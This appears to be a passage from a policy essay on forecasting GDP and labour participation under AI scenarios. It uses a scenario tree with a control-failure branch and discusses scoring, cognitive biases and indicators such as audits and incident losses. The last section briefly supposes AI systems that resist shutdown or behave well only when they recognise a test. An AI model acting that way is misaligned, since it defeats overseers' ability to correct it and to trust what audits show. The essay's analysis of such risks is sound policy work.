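The tree starts from the probabilities that the economists in that survey gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure by 2050 is 0.5% with slow progress, 2% with moderate progress and 15% with rapid progress.

The tree extends the economists' GDP growth forecasts for each scenario to 2050, as Karger and colleagues do. It treats those forecasts as conditional on alignment and control succeeding, because the median forecasts barely reflect the possibility of catastrophe. It models failure as a recoverable catastrophe that leaves GDP in 2050 at half its 2025 level and labour force participation at 45%.

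| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Chance of failure within it | 0.5% | 2% | 15% | 3.2% |
| Share of total risk | 6% | 29% | 65% | 100% |
| GDP in 2050 if AI succeeds (2025 = 100) | 164 | 195 | 231 | 187 |
| Participation in 2050 if AI succeeds | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% |

The total risk is 0.386 × 0.5% + 0.474 × 2% + 0.14 × 15%, or 3.2%. About 65% of it comes from the rapid scenario, which most of the economists think unlikely.

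The published forecast would then look like this, with p at 3.2%.

| | If AI succeeds (mean) | If AI fails | Overall mean | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2050 (2025 = 100) | 187 | 50 | 183 | 195 |
| Participation in 2050 | 57.6% | 45% | 57.2% | 57.0% |

Both medians are the moderate scenario's figures, and they would be the same if p were zero. Mean GDP is about five points lower than in a tree with no failures, where it would be 188. The tree has only one value per branch, so its medians are coarse. A real forecast would have a spread within each branch, and its median would move slightly.

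The mean across successful futures is also slightly below that 188. Rapid progress makes up 14% of all futures but only 12.3% of the successful ones, because futures with rapid progress fail more often. A forecaster who reports output "if AI goes well" therefore gives rapid progress slightly less weight than the survey did.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total risk | Share from rapid progress | Mean GDP in 2050 |
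|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 65% | 182.7 |
| Failure destroys all output | 3.2% | 65% | 181.1 |
| The same 3.2% risk in every scenario | 3.2% | 14% | 183.6 |
| Risks of 1%, 2.5% and 5% | 2.3% | 31% | 184.6 |
| Risk under slow progress is 5% | 5.0% | 42% | 180.7 |
| Risk under rapid progress is 30% | 5.3% | 79% | 178.9 |
| Rapid progress is twice as likely | 5.2% | 81% | 186.1 |

The fourth row uses the LEAP experts' medians for slow and rapid progress by 2050 and assumes 2.5% for moderate progress. The experts' medians cover only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. With these numbers, the moderate scenario contributes about half of the risk, so the concentration in the rapid branch comes from the 15% figure, which is three times the panel's median.

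Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises mean output, even though it also raises the risk of catastrophe by more than half. With a 15% chance of failure, output in the rapid scenario averages 204, compared with 192 in the moderate one. The rapid scenario's average drops below the moderate one's once its chance of failure exceeds about 21%. A government that cared only about expected GDP would welcome faster progress whenever the chance of failure was below that threshold, which is a good reason to publish p and the failure branch alongside the mean.

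The possibility of failure changes average labour force participation much less than output, and could raise or lower it. If survivors had to work to rebuild, and participation after a catastrophe were 65% instead of 45%, the overall mean would be 57.9%. In either case, failure changes the mean by less than half a percentage point, compared with a gap of 4.2 points between slow and rapid progress. The participation rate also excludes people killed in the catastrophe. With 270 million adults and participation at 57.6%, the labour force is 156 million. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of those adults and participation fell to 45%, the labour force would be 109 million, or 30% smaller.

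### A conditional forecast is not an effect

Subtracting the failure branch from the success branch can give a badly wrong estimate of the harm from losing control, because the two groups of futures differ in other ways. For example, AI may also advance slowly in the futures where people keep control.

Suppose that failure always leaves the economy 20% smaller than it would have been at the same level of AI progress. In the tree above, the failed futures would then have an average GDP of 173, only about 7% below the successful ones. Most failures happen in the rapid scenario, where the economy would be large anyway, so comparing the averages hides nearly two-thirds of the damage.

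Comparing success and failure within each scenario removes most of this error. Some error remains because "rapid progress" covers both systems that barely fit the description and systems that far exceed it, and the more capable systems may be both more productive and harder to control. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about the job losses they attribute to AI, because worlds with fast and slow progress probably differ in more than AI's capabilities.

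A government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if it acted. Forecasters can answer that more directly if asked to compare the same world with and without the policy, such as compulsory audits. Karger and colleagues asked for such comparisons for six policies, including retraining and basic income, but none was meant to prevent a catastrophe. The answers are still only judgements about cause and effect. Evidence of the audits' actual effects would have to come from something like a staggered rollout, in which some companies or countries adopted them before others.

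If the condition is worded so that the panel can conclude people kept control just because nothing terrible happened, a lucky escape counts as control. It would be better to judge control partly by tests along the way, such as whether operators could shut a system down when they tried.

### Branches that nobody can score

Forecasters can learn from most of their errors, but not from failing to predict extinction. The usual penalty for a probability forecast, the Brier score, is the square of the error. If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 20% chance has a penalty of 0.04, while someone who said 0.1% has a penalty of 0.000001. The lower estimate scores better whenever anyone is alive to compare them. Forecasters who care about their record therefore have a reason to say zero, even if they believe the risk is higher.

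After a recoverable catastrophe, people could still score the forecasts, but they would have too few cases to learn much. Among 1,000 comparable forecasts, a risk of 0.5% should produce about five failures and a risk of 2% about twenty, but for AI we can observe only one history of the world. In the worked tree, the branch where AI advances rapidly and then fails has a 2.1% chance of happening, so its forecasts of output and jobs will probably never be tested.

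One remedy is to score the early parts of the tree, such as which level of progress has arrived by 2030 and how fast the economy has grown. CBO's annual reviews are a model for this. Some evidence suggests, however, that early scores reveal little about p. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. The scores did show that both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, which matters for the capability half of the tree, but they were little help in choosing between a p of 0.1% and one of 10%.

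*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes another remedy, reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, so nobody has to wait for the event. In a 2021 experiment by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, participants scored this way did about as well on checkable questions as those scored on outcomes. The result is some evidence that reciprocal scoring encourages effort and honesty. However, the method can't correct an error that the whole group shares, and the Olympiad forecast suggests that such errors happen with AI.

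### Vivid stories and tiny probabilities

People using a scenario tree may imagine each branch in detail, which makes it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension for any reason, yet the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%).

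Dividing an outcome into parts has a similar effect. When Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through many detailed futures, they gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The branches of a tree must add up to 100%, but the most detailed ones still get too much probability, which leaves too little for the plain ones. If the failure branch listed a rogue system, a pandemic and a war while the success branch said only "AI goes well", p would probably be too high.

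A forecaster can ask a panel for the overall chance of failure before dividing it up, and can describe the successful futures in as much detail as the failures. Asking half the panel in the opposite order would show how much the order affects the answers. These precautions are sensible given the psychology, but the experiments with diplomats and invasions don't show how well they would work in an eight-hour survey about AI.

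Very small probabilities are hard to state even without a story. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. Another group saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "one in how many". Their median was about one in 30 million, lower by a factor of about 600,000. The difference doesn't show which answer was better. Rare natural accidents may be poor comparisons for a new technology, and may have pulled the second group's estimates too low.

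Experts and practised forecasters should do better than that, but McCaslin and colleagues list low probabilities, long horizons and conditional questions among the difficulties of their study. Participants also made some forecasts very quickly. In the worked tree, an error in the smallest number, the slow branch's 0.5% risk, can also matter a lot because that branch covers over a third of all futures. Raising that risk to 5% lifts the total from 3.2% to 5.0%.

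A forecast could therefore give p as a range and show the results at both ends. Forecasters could also answer in both formats and explain any difference. These steps make a poor estimate easier to spot, but they don't necessarily make it accurate.

### Incident losses, audits and judges

Near-term indicators give forecasters a chance to update p before a catastrophe. Suppose that under rapid progress the chance of failure by 2050 is 15%. A forecaster thinks a single AI incident costing over $100 billion would happen by 2030 in 60% of the futures that later fail, and in 20% of those that don't. If such an incident happens,

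updated p = (0.15 × 0.6) ÷ (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 35%.

If no incident happens, p falls to 8%. With the rest of the worked tree unchanged, the total risk would be about 6.0% after an incident and 2.3% without one. Publishing both numbers in advance would stop the forecaster from explaining away either result.

People disagree about which indicators matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that sceptics would respond mainly to lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI, while the concerned group's most important questions were about alignment. A useful tree would include losses from incidents for the sceptics and, for the concerned group, the results of audits that test whether a system follows its instructions and accepts correction.

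Losses will rise as more firms use AI, even if every system gets safer, so a forecaster should measure losses relative to use. A year without losses is weak evidence that a system is safe if it would misbehave only once it had enough power. Audits could detect such a system earlier, unless it recognised the test and behaved well during it.

McCaslin and colleagues showed that interviews can find questions whose answers forecasters say would change their minds. They propose checking whether forecasters update as they said they would, starting in 2030, when the first of these questions resolve. Until then, the case for indicators rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using fewer questions per interview or using language models to help.

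Judging panels are necessary because no statistical agency measures whether AI is under control. Karger and colleagues only asked respondents to imagine a panel, so there is no actual ruling to examine. Two judges could reasonably choose different scenarios for the same world, because each scenario combines research, creative work, business and robotics, which may progress at different rates. Many respondents who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

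Control would be harder to judge than capability, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. By contrast, anyone can check CBO's condition by looking up whether Congress has changed the law. A panel on AI would need access to incident reports and audit results, and members who don't work for the companies involved. Before relying on such a panel, a forecaster could give the same past incidents to two separate panels and publish how often they agreed.
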